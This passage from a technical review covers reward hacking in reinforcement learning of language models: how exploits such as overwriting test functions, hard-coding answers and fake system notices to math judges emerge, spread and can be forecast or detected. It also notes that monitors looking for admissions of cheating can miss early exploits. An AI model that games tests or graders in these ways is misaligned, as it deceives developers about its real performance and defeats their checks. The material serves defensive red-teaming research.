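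These runs are good evidence that both factors matter, at least for this policy and these judges. They do not show how often the factors predict different exploits in practice, since the team chose pairs for which the predictions would differ. Natural fine-tuning data might also create propensities differently, and a larger policy might find exploits outside the 14 patterns.

### Why another exploit can take over later

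The first exploit to spread does not always dominate at the end. In three of the four runs from the table's first two settings, the later exploit reached onset 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The later exploit's exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5.

Exposure did not predict these takeovers because it describes the starting policy, and training changes both the policy and the answers competing within each group. In the first setting, the judge initially accepted about 22% of all answers, so patterns it accepted 61% and 90% of the time were both well above average. Both spread, but the 61% pattern was several times as common as the other and collected more rewards. Once it filled most of each group, average acceptance approached 61%, and it no longer had much advantage over the rest of its group, while the 90% pattern still did.

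For another exploit to take over later, the policy must also keep producing it. In one run, claiming a proof had a higher false-positive rate than claiming a superior method, but the policy had stopped claiming proofs, so claiming a superior method remained dominant. Across all the experiments, a second exploit emerged later in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first.

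A red team can expect an exploit with high exposure to appear early in the run. A rarer exploit that passes the tests more reliably also deserves attention, because it may replace the first one.

### Blocking one exploit

If a developer fixes one weakness but leaves the starting policy and the rest of the grader unchanged, the other exploits keep the same exposures. Removing the blocked exploit from the ranking should show which one training will find next. Lyu and colleagues tested this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern.

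In two of the runs, blocking the pattern with the highest false-positive rate did not change which exploit the policy found first. Fixing whatever the grader wrongly accepts most often may therefore have no effect on what the policy learns first.

In the other two runs, they blocked the original winner, but exploitation still began, only 10 and 20 steps later. In one run, the pattern with the second-highest exposure took over, as predicted. In the other, the prediction failed, the only failure in the four runs. The fake system notice had the highest remaining exposure, but the judge accepted it only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for the policy's ordinary answers. It therefore had almost no advantage and never spread. The pattern that did spread ranked third in exposure. The score that accounts for average acceptance also failed to predict it, ranking it second.

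Models also switch exploits when the reward comes from running code. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming-contest problems, using weak tests open to the same three exploits as the grader in the *Transmissible Strategy* study. When the team blocked some of the exploits, the model switched to those that still earned a reward. Replacing the weak tests with a complete test suite during training suppressed the hacking, but it returned quickly when the team restored the weak tests.

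A patch can also block the visible form of an exploit and leave its mechanism intact. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies simulated rule systems, including ones for drug patents and credit cards, and adds a new rule after each loophole a model finds. The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of these systems, and the models kept finding loopholes throughout, although scores in most systems had peaked early. Many of the new rules dealt with the wording of an exploit, so the model could obey them and still use the same trick. Loopholes found by reinforcement learning also survived the accumulating rules longer than those found by EvoPrompt, a method that searches over prompts. These systems are very different from coding tasks, but the result gives a red team some reason to test repairs against a trained attacker as well as a prompted one.

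After a repair, the red team should measure exposure again with fresh samples. If several exploits have similar exposures, it makes sense to repair all of them before the run, since fixing only the most likely one may delay exploitation by just a few training steps.

### Applying exposure to test suites

A test suite usually gives the same program the same result every time, so the false-positive rate for a particular wrong program on a particular task is either 0 or 1. Exposure is then the expected number of wrong programs that pass per training step. A developer can measure it directly by sampling the starting policy on the target run's tasks, running the tests, and counting the wrong programs that pass.

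No published study seems to have tested whether ranking exploits this way predicts what a policy learns from an ordinary test suite. The idea is an inference from the math experiments, with some indirect support from code. In Zhang's comparison on short Python problems, for example, the untrained model's false passes were a good predictor of which problems would produce false passes during training.

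The false-positive rate is still useful for a whole category of exploits, because some attempts fail. Suppose a policy tries to special-case the tests in 3% of 256 samples and guesses the right cases half the time. It also tampers with the tests by replacing the test function in 0.5% of samples, which always works. Special-casing has an exposure of 3.8 and tampering has 1.3, so special-casing should spread first. If special-casing continues to fail half the time, tampering could overtake it later, just as the more reliable patterns did with the math judges.

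Something like this may have happened in the runs by Beigi and colleagues, where the reward was the share of weak tests passed. Programs that did well on the weak tests but solved only part of the problem became more common first. Outright hacks then replaced them and reached about 65% of samples. This may be because a hack can pass every test, while a partial solution may fail a few, but the team did not test this explanation.

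How a developer groups the exploits also affects the ranking. Suppose each step uses 32 of 250 tasks, as in the earlier example, with eight samples per task. A bug that the policy writes 40% of the time on one task has an exposure of about 0.4, because that task supplies one sample per step on average. A tampering trick that appears in 0.2% of samples but works on every task has an exposure of about 0.5. A developer who judged the trick by its frequency on a single task would consider it 200 times less important than the bug.

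Even an exposure calculated across all tasks can predict the wrong exploit. Deng and colleagues found this in their environment that rewards passing the example tests. Among the programs that passed only those examples, incorrect attempts at a real solution were fairly common before hacking spread, and obvious hard-coding was much rarer. Counting them would have ranked the incorrect attempts first, but hard-coding came to dominate training. This is again probably because hard-coding is a reusable habit, while the incorrect attempts were unrelated bugs. A ranking for code should therefore keep unrelated bugs separate and give extra weight to exploits that work on many tasks.

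Task difficulty matters here as well. A program that always passes has an *f* of 1, which reduces the more detailed score to

*p*√((1 − *q*)/*q*),

where *q* is now the share of samples on a task that pass. An exploit that the policy writes 1% of the time scores 0.02 on a task with a 20% pass rate and 0.005 on one with an 80% pass rate. Adding up this score over the tasks might give a better prediction than counting wrong passes, though this is untested too.

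The exposure level of 1.92 almost certainly does not carry over from the math experiments. In the overwrite-tests runs, the starting policy replaced or tried to replace the test function in 0.09% of samples. With 256 samples per step, its exposure was at most 0.23, yet the exploit later became dominant. The models, learning rates and kinds of exploit all differed from those in the math experiments, so developers would need to find a separate level for each type of training run.

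This also affects how many samples the audit needs. For the math judges, 4,000 samples were enough, because a pattern at the lowest exposure that led to exploitation would have appeared at least about 30 times. The same number would contain only three or four attempts to overwrite the tests, which is probably enough to notice the exploit but too few to rank it reliably against others.

### When the attacker differs from the target policy

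Exposure depends on the policy that will be trained, but a red team often uses a different model or prompt. Telling the attacker to hack, using a stronger model, or showing the attacker the reference solution changes how often it produces each exploit. A ranking based on the attacker's samples may therefore not predict which exploit the planned run will find first.

A test that prompts models to find exploits can miss differences in how often they use exploits unprompted. EleutherAI fine-tuned two models on exploits, and they did equally well when told to look for new kinds. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits at least five times as often as Qwen 3 32B. EleutherAI suspects that this difference explains why its Qwen models were so slow to learn hacking through RL.

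An attacker that can read the tests can hard-code all the expected answers in one attempt. A policy that can't see the tests may almost never use this exploit, because it would have to guess the answers or build up to them through partial rewards.

A strong attacker still helps because it can find exploits that the target run has not revealed. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, describes an agent tasked with hacking the coding environments before training. The agent found many routes that the developers had not seen during training and that their existing cleanup did not cover. The developers closed these routes and reran the agent until it could find no more. The policy may never have tried some of these exploits, and others may have gone unnoticed in earlier runs.

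A red team can combine the two kinds of search by having the attacker find exploits that the tests accept, then having the developer measure how often the target policy produces each one under the target run's own prompt. The ranking can then include rare but serious exploits without letting the attacker decide their order.

For very short exploits, the developer may not need to sample. Lyu and colleagues repeated their analysis using the probability that the fine-tuned policy assigned to each pattern's typical strings instead of the pattern's measured propensity. The separation between patterns that reached onset and the rest was almost unchanged, at 97.6%. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens in a string reduced the separation to 54.3%, hardly better than chance, because averaging favors short, repetitive strings. The method is harder to apply to programs, because the same exploit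 can take many forms and the developer would need to add up the probabilities of all of them.

### Do other models pass the exploitable tasks more often?

If an attacker's findings apply to other models, those models might pass the exploitable tasks more often than similar tasks. Rajan's results fit this idea. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the average pass rate was 63.5% on the 28 exploitable tasks and 25.7% on the other 21. After adjusting for difficulty, the gap was 28.6 points.

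Most of the gap arises because these tasks are easy to pass. With one attacker run, about 9% of random sets of equally difficult and passable tasks had a gap at least as large (*p* = 0.09). A small effect remained after Rajan pooled three runs (*p* = 0.014), but 35 of the 39 tasks that the attacker had passed in any run were also exploitable, which left only four for comparison.

The attacker that did not see the reference is closer to a real policy, but its results were less predictive. Submissions did only 5.9 points better on the 14 tasks it exploited in its first run, and random tasks of equal difficulty matched that gap 26% of the time. The effect is also sensitive to errors in the audit. For the original attack by Claude Sonnet 4, the gap was 14.1 points when Rajan counted every task it had passed, but 7.6 points after he removed the three tasks where it had reproduced the reference.

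One of the systems he examined had been trained with RL on coding tasks from R2E-Gym. It solved 43% of the 14 tasks in Rajan's unchecked list and 29% of the others, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.53). In any case, a higher pass rate would not show that a model had used an exploit, and someone would have to inspect the programs to establish that.

Rajan did this for passing submissions to the DeepSWE benchmark and confirmed 12 patches as wrong. The audit covered 103 tasks that were "not already fixed or excluded". His attacks had exploited 9 of 112 tasks, so he appears to have set those 9 aside. If so, all 12 wrong patches passed on tasks where the attacks had found nothing. The new tests he wrote for the eight affected tasks rejected 31 of 437 passing patches from all the models on the leaderboard, although 19 of those 31 had not been reviewed. An attacker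 looking for shortcuts can evidently miss errors that other models make while trying to solve the task.

### Using fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning

A target run is expensive to repeat, so a cheaper form of training would be useful for studying how exploits emerge. In its work on early indicators, EleutherAI replaced RL with supervised fine-tuning on examples of exploits. This allowed many more experiments, gave a more predictable learning curve, and avoided technical problems the group had when trying to train GPT-OSS 20B with RL.

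The experiment used an expanded version of djinn, EleutherAI's collection of coding problems with exploitable graders. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 kinds of exploit and saved copies of the model during training. The group then tried to predict from the earliest copies which other kinds of exploit the model would eventually use in more than 10% of its answers.

Such exploits were initially too rare to measure cheaply, so the group used a method it calls *reasoning interpolation*:

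1. Fine-tune another copy of the model to answer coding problems with exploits, without showing any reasoning.
2. Let this copy, called the donor, write out its reasoning before it answers.
3. Give the opening words of that reasoning to the model under study and let it continue.
4. Count the exploits, and weight each one by how likely the model under study was to write that opening itself, relative to the donor.

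The weighting is the same as in Angell and colleagues' method for estimating rare outputs. It should recover the model's natural exploit rate if the donor's openings cover the usual routes to an exploit, but early in training they did not. For the first saved copy of the model, ordinary sampling gave an exploit rate of about 0.03%, while the weighted estimate was 100,000 times lower. The two were closer once exploits were common, although the method is noisy enough that a few weighted estimates then exceeded 100%.

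The model's reasoning helps explain the low estimates. In one early copy, 62.5% of 56 exploits followed reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 exploits in a later copy. Early exploits seemed mostly accidental, while the donor's openings steered the model toward deliberate ones. A red team that searches only for an intention to cheat could likewise underestimate an exploit's propensity early in training, when a prediction would be most useful.

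The change in the estimates was more informative than their size. Using the first three checkpoints, the method scored every kind of exploit that later became common above every kind that did not. With openings from an unrelated donor model, it ranked 82% of these pairs of common and uncommon exploits correctly, and with openings written by Claude, 52%, which is about chance. Ranking by the probability of example exploits written straight after the prompt, without reasoning, was correct for only 45% of pairs. This suggests that the shortcut that worked for short math answers may not work for programs.

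The perfect score is weak evidence, as EleutherAI acknowledges. There were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten negatives came from a model trained on ordinary coding and math data, so the method mainly had to distinguish that model from one trained to exploit. Only two kinds of exploit stayed rare in the model trained to exploit, too few to show that the method can predict which exploits a single run will learn.

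Fine-tuning also leaves out the selection process that exposure is meant to capture. It teaches whatever examples the developers provide, even if the model would never have written them and the target run's tests would reject them. Fine-tuning can therefore show that a model can learn a kind of exploit, but not that the target run would find that exploit first. Lyu and colleagues used fine-tuning only to change the starting propensities, then let RL determine which exploit spread.

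## Predicting when exploitation takes over a run

A policy can have access to an exploit long before the exploit affects a run. In the overwrite-tests runs, the starting policy occasionally tried to replace the test function, but it took 80 to 100 steps to exploit the loophole regularly. A developer who stopped training at step 50 would probably have got an honest model despite the faulty tests. So finding an exploit isn't enough for a developer to know how long the target run can safely last.

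### Choosing a threshold for onset

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the samples are hacks, a later threshold than the sustained 20% that Lu and colleagues use. *Steering RL Training*, an account of the overwrite-tests experiment, instead counts a run as hacked once hacks outnumber correct solutions in a training step. A step with 25% hacks, 15% correct solutions and 60% failures would meet this definition, but its hack rate is only half of what Deng and colleagues require.

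*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) dates the onset of exploitation to when a run shows both visible shortcuts in the outputs and a gap between the exploitable reward and a clean one. The method tries 12 pairs of thresholds on each run and takes the most frequent onset step. Policies learned to exploit a grader's preference for a certain tone or vocabulary earlier than a preference for self-praise.

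The measured onset of hacking depends as much on the definition of a hack as on the threshold. In the overwrite testbed, Deng and colleagues count every sample with a harmful test function as a hack, even if the sample also solves the problem. A test function is harmful if it accepts a placeholder that returns 0, rejects the reference solution, or checks less than the real tests do. *Steering RL Training* does not count samples that replace the test function but still solve the problem, so Deng and colleagues' broader rule can give an earlier onset.

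### How SimHack works

To study when hacking begins, Deng and colleagues recorded 325 GRPO runs of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems. The runs used about 19.3 million samples and 9,000 GPU-hours. In 305 runs the policy could overwrite the tests, and in the other 20 it could earn the reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. The team labeled every sample as correct, hacking or other.

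Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the model's weights and the text of its programs. It tracks only how likely each of the three labels is on each task:

1. The team samples the starting policy on every task to estimate the three probabilities. In the overwrite testbed, they drew 1,024 samples per task.
2. For each simulated step, SimHack takes the tasks that the planned run would use and draws random outcomes from their probabilities. One task might get two correct samples, no hacks and 14 others.
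3. It gives each outcome its reward and compares it with the rest of the group, as GRPO does.
4. It then updates the probabilities on all the tasks, including those that were not in the batch.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the planned run would end. The team simulates the whole run 100 times to get a range of onset steps.

The update in step 4 works on log-odds. For each task, SimHack keeps the logarithm of the ratio between hacking and other samples, and the same for correct and other samples. Let Δ be how far training has moved one of these from its starting value. Apart from a term that smooths the changes over time, one step gives

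Δ_new = (1 + *ηa*)Δ + *ηb*,

where *η* follows the learning rate. The values of *a* and *b* depend on the outcomes sampled in that step. The first amplifies or shrinks the change that has already built up on the task. The second adds a new change, which is how a hack on one task can make hacking more likely on a task where the policy has never hacked.

The overwrite testbed has 992 tasks, which make almost a million pairs, too many to estimate the influence within each pair separately. SimHack instead learns two short lists of numbers for each task, one for how it influences other tasks and one for how it responds to them. The team chooses these numbers to make the behavior in a few real runs, called reference runs, as probable as possible at every step.

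A simplified example shows why a takeover can look sudden. Suppose a policy starts with 10% correct samples and 0.1% hacks on a task, and the log-odds of hacking rise by 0.07 per step while those of a correct solution stay the same. Hacks make up 1% of samples after 33 steps, 9% after 66 and 50% after 99. The log-odds of hacking rise steadily, but most of the increase in the hack rate comes in the last third of the steps. A 20% threshold would put onset at about step 79, 20 steps earlier than a 50% threshold.

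### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with one setup, and used it to forecast the onset in eight setups for the 4B model. They repeatedly split the ten real runs of each 4B setup at random into two groups of five. One group's median onset was the target, and the other group's median served as a competing forecast.

| Setup for the 4B model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
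|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Tasks with most initial hacking first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Tasks with most initial hacking last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest tasks first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 samples per task | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 samples per task | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

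The zero errors are probably an artifact of the scoring. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to any run that never reaches onset, so if no run with the lower learning rate reached it, both forecasts would match automatically. When that learning rate is excluded, the average error rises to 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the other forecast, so SimHack still has about half the error.

SimHack also ranked the setups better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between its predicted order and the real one, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs. It can beat real runs because 100 simulations average out much of the luck in any single run. The medians it predicted are also noisy, since each comes from only five runs. If two such medians differ by 23.5% on average, even a perfect forecast would miss by roughly 17% (23.5/√2). SimHack's 11.3% error is therefore about as good as this test could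 show, and chance probably helped.

A developer deciding when to stop may care more about unusually early onsets than about the median. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which 20% of runs reach onset, and penalized late forecasts four times as heavily as early ones. SimHack's forecasts were barely better than those from five real runs, with an average penalty of 7.9% against 8.3%, and were worse on three of the eight setups.

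The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the 4B model took 49. The 133 GPU-hours exclude sampling from the larger model before training. If the team drew 1,024 samples on all 992 tasks, it drew about a million in total, roughly 20 times as many as a 200-step run draws at the default settings. Sampling takes less compute than training, and the team needs to do it only once for each starting policy, but SimHack makes most sense for someone comparing many setups.

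### Why one red-team run is weak evidence about timing

Luck had a large effect on onset in the real runs. When the tasks with the most initial hacking came last, the median onsets of two groups of five runs differed by 45% on average, although only the random draws had changed. *Steering RL Training* reports a similar problem with testing methods for preventing hacking. Most runs either stayed almost free of hacking or broke out to rates of 40% to 60%, so a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion about a method.

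If a red team runs the exact setup of the target run once and sees onset at step 150, the target run is as likely to reach onset before step 150 as after it. With five red-team runs, the target run still has a one-in-six chance of reaching onset before all of them. After *k* runs, the chance is 1/(*k* + 1), so the red team would need 19 runs to bring it down to 5%. A run that ends without onset is a censored observation and leaves the same uncertainty about the next run.

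### Group size, learning rate and task order

A red team also has to match the target run's settings. Deng and colleagues found that drawing more samples per task can make exploitation start earlier. They suggest that a larger group of samples is more likely to contain a rare hack, which training can then reinforce.

GRPO's advantage formula gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose the policy cannot solve a task but hacks it in 0.1% of samples. A group of 16 contains a hack 1.6% of the time, and a group of 64 does 6.2% of the time. The advantage of a lone passing program is (*n* − 1)/√*n*, which is 3.75 in the smaller group and 7.9 in the larger one. Each sample has less weight in the larger group's average, but the expected update toward the exploit still roughly doubles. On tasks the policy often solves, group size makes little difference to the advantage.

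A run with larger groups may start exploiting the tests in fewer steps but still use more samples to get there. With 16 tasks per step, raising the group size from 16 to 64 raises the total from 256 to 1,024 samples per step, so the run with larger groups uses fewer samples only if it reaches onset in less than a quarter of the steps. But if a red team saves money by using smaller groups than the target run, exploitation could start later in its test than it would in the target run.

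The learning rate has a more direct effect, because SimHack multiplies each step's change by it. Lowering the rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003, as one of the eight setups did, cuts each change to 43%. In the simplified example above, hacks would then reach half of samples at about step 230 instead of step 99. This would explain why the real runs with the lower rate seem not to have reached onset. A lower rate also slows honest learning, so a later onset doesn't necessarily give the developer a better model.

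Task order can also affect when hacking starts. Developers often train on easy tasks before hard ones, but in these experiments hacking began earlier with that order than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that training on easy tasks first concentrates hard tasks late in training, when few correct programs are left to compete with the hacks. This explanation fits the earlier evidence from Lu and colleagues that hacking emerges faster on hard tasks, but nobody has tested it directly.

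The team then used SimHack to choose four task orders from their own hand-made designs. In real training, these orders delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four simple ones: random, easiest first, and the tasks with the most initial hacking first or last. The policies also solved about 5% more problems honestly before onset. Across the eight orders, SimHack's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the real results. Delaying onset gives the developer more time, but the tests remain exploitable. An order with earlier onset may be better for a red team that wants to find exploits quickly.

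### Does the initial hacking rate predict onset?

In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a policy with a higher hacking rate before training sometimes took longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. They contrast this with Prime Intellect's finding that the initial rate was informative. The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons.

Prime Intellect changed only the secretly rewarded word, keeping the model, task and training settings the same. Among words that started in more than about 1% of stories, each doubling of the initial rate moved the onset of exploitation roughly three to five steps earlier. This is roughly what a log-odds model would predict, because doubling a small rate raises its log-odds by about 0.7. With math judges, Lyu and colleagues found a steeper relationship under fixed settings, with the onset step roughly inversely proportional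 to exposure.

The pattern is less clear for rarer words. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, and two of the words fit this. "Ocean", which started at 0.47%, took 44 steps to reach half of the stories, only one step fewer than the rarer "copper". But "Tuesday", the rarest word, still hadn't reached half after 100 steps. Each starting rate is based on so few stories that some of the difference may be chance.

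"Tuesday" was also harder to fit into a story about an ancient forest. As it spread, the rates of nine other tracked words changed by more than five percentage points because the model had started writing a different kind of story. "Copper" fit without such a change because it could describe a key or the color of leaves. An exploit that requires a different kind of program may likewise spread more slowly than one the policy can add to its usual answer.

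Prime Intellect's other experiments show that the initial rate is not enough even for a single word. The company secretly rewarded "silver" and changed how it scored the visible task, which asked for a short text that met several formatting rules. The prompts were identical, so the initial rate should have been the same each time:

| Scoring of the visible task | Steps until half of outputs contained "silver" |
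|---|---|
| Must pass every check | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 47 |
| Any one check is enough | 51 |
| Average of all checks | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was almost impossible, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. It also spread fairly quickly when the task was trivial, because the word was then the only remaining way to earn more reward. That last result probably doesn't apply to pass/fail test suites, because a program that solves an easy task already earns the full reward.

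Khalifa and colleagues also saw very different outcomes from similar initial hacking rates. After fine-tuning on the same data, Qwen2.5-7B came to hack almost every time during RL, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero throughout. Hacking generally began earlier when the fine-tuning data contained a higher share of hacks, but only among versions of the same model.

The initial rate is therefore most useful for comparing exploits, or versions of one policy, under a fixed training setup. It predicts poorly when the model or the setup changes, and a red team that uses a cheaper model usually changes both.

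### Why hard-coding overtook ordinary mistakes

A single rate for all wrong programs can also mislead. In the testbed that rewards passing the visible examples, hard-coding came to dominate training even though failed attempts at a real solution were more common at first.

Deng and colleagues count a program as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and none of the remaining tests. A program with a partly correct method that fails on edge cases goes into the "other" group, although it earns the same reward as a hack. This rule can still misclassify programs. For one of the three tasks that SimHack rated most likely to spread hacking, a sample program reverses every string in a list and joins them in reverse order. It stores no answers, so it could come from an honest misunderstanding of the problem.

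The most likely explanation is again that hard-coding transfers between tasks and most mistakes do not. The *b* term in SimHack's update represents this transfer, and the team used it to rank tasks by how strongly a hack on one would encourage hacking on others. The simulator can't confirm the explanation, though, because samples labeled "other" have no influence on other tasks by assumption.

Before the target run, a developer might therefore repair or remove the tasks that spread hacking most, even if other tasks produce more wrong programs that pass their tests.

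### Forecasts need known exploits

SimHack predicts the timing of exploits that the developer already knows about. Deng and colleagues studied two known loopholes and had a detector for each. An unfamiliar exploit would have no category of its own and could end up among the "other" samples, where SimHack would not account for its influence.

SimHack was fitted separately for each loophole. For the visible-examples testbed, it was fitted on five runs of the small model, and its forecast was compared with five runs of the larger one. No experiment shows that a simulator fitted on one exploit can predict when another will begin. SimHack also needs new reference runs for new tasks, because it learns each task's influence individually.

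The reference runs must also contain enough hacking to fit the simulator. Deng and colleagues used Qwen 3 models, which readily learned to exploit these two loopholes. But EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly under RL in the djinn testbed, so a red team using that testbed might have had no takeover to fit the simulator to.

When an exploit never appears in the initial samples, SimHack replaces its zero rate with a small positive one, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the simplified example, assuming a rate of one in a million instead of one in 10,000 would delay the predicted onset by about 66 steps, but 1,024 samples per task are too few to distinguish between those rates.

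### Warning signs during the run

A developer can also look for signs of an approaching takeover after the target run has started, but there may not be much time. In Prime Intellect's runs, "silver" went from almost no outputs to half of them in roughly 20 steps, so a check every 50 steps could miss the whole rise. The company also tracked how much the hidden reward varied within each group of samples, but this variation peaked within two steps of the point where "silver" reached half of outputs, too late to serve as a warning.

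Beigi and colleagues found an earlier signal by questioning the policy. At saved points in a run, they gave it a programming task with a proposed solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how the policy might exploit a gap between the two. They withheld the test results. Two other models scored the policy's answers from 0 to 5.

The policy's scores rose in a regular order, first for judging correctness, then for predicting the tests, and finally for describing exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Policies with high scores but little visible hacking hacked heavily later in training. The ordinary measures gave less warning. The share of really correct programs kept rising to 49% at around step 100, then fell to 12% as hacks took over.

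On one sorting task, the policy's assessment of its own exploit also changed. At step 40, it returned an object that compares equal to everything and judged this to be a valid solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not sort anything but would pass the tests. A monitor that looks for admissions of cheating would have missed the exploit at step 40.

This method requires the developer to start the target run, so it cannot replace a check done before the run. A red team could use it on its own runs to see how early the scores rise before exploitation takes over. Because the policy describes exploits in its own words, its answers might also reveal one the developer had not considered, although the experiments covered only three planted tricks.
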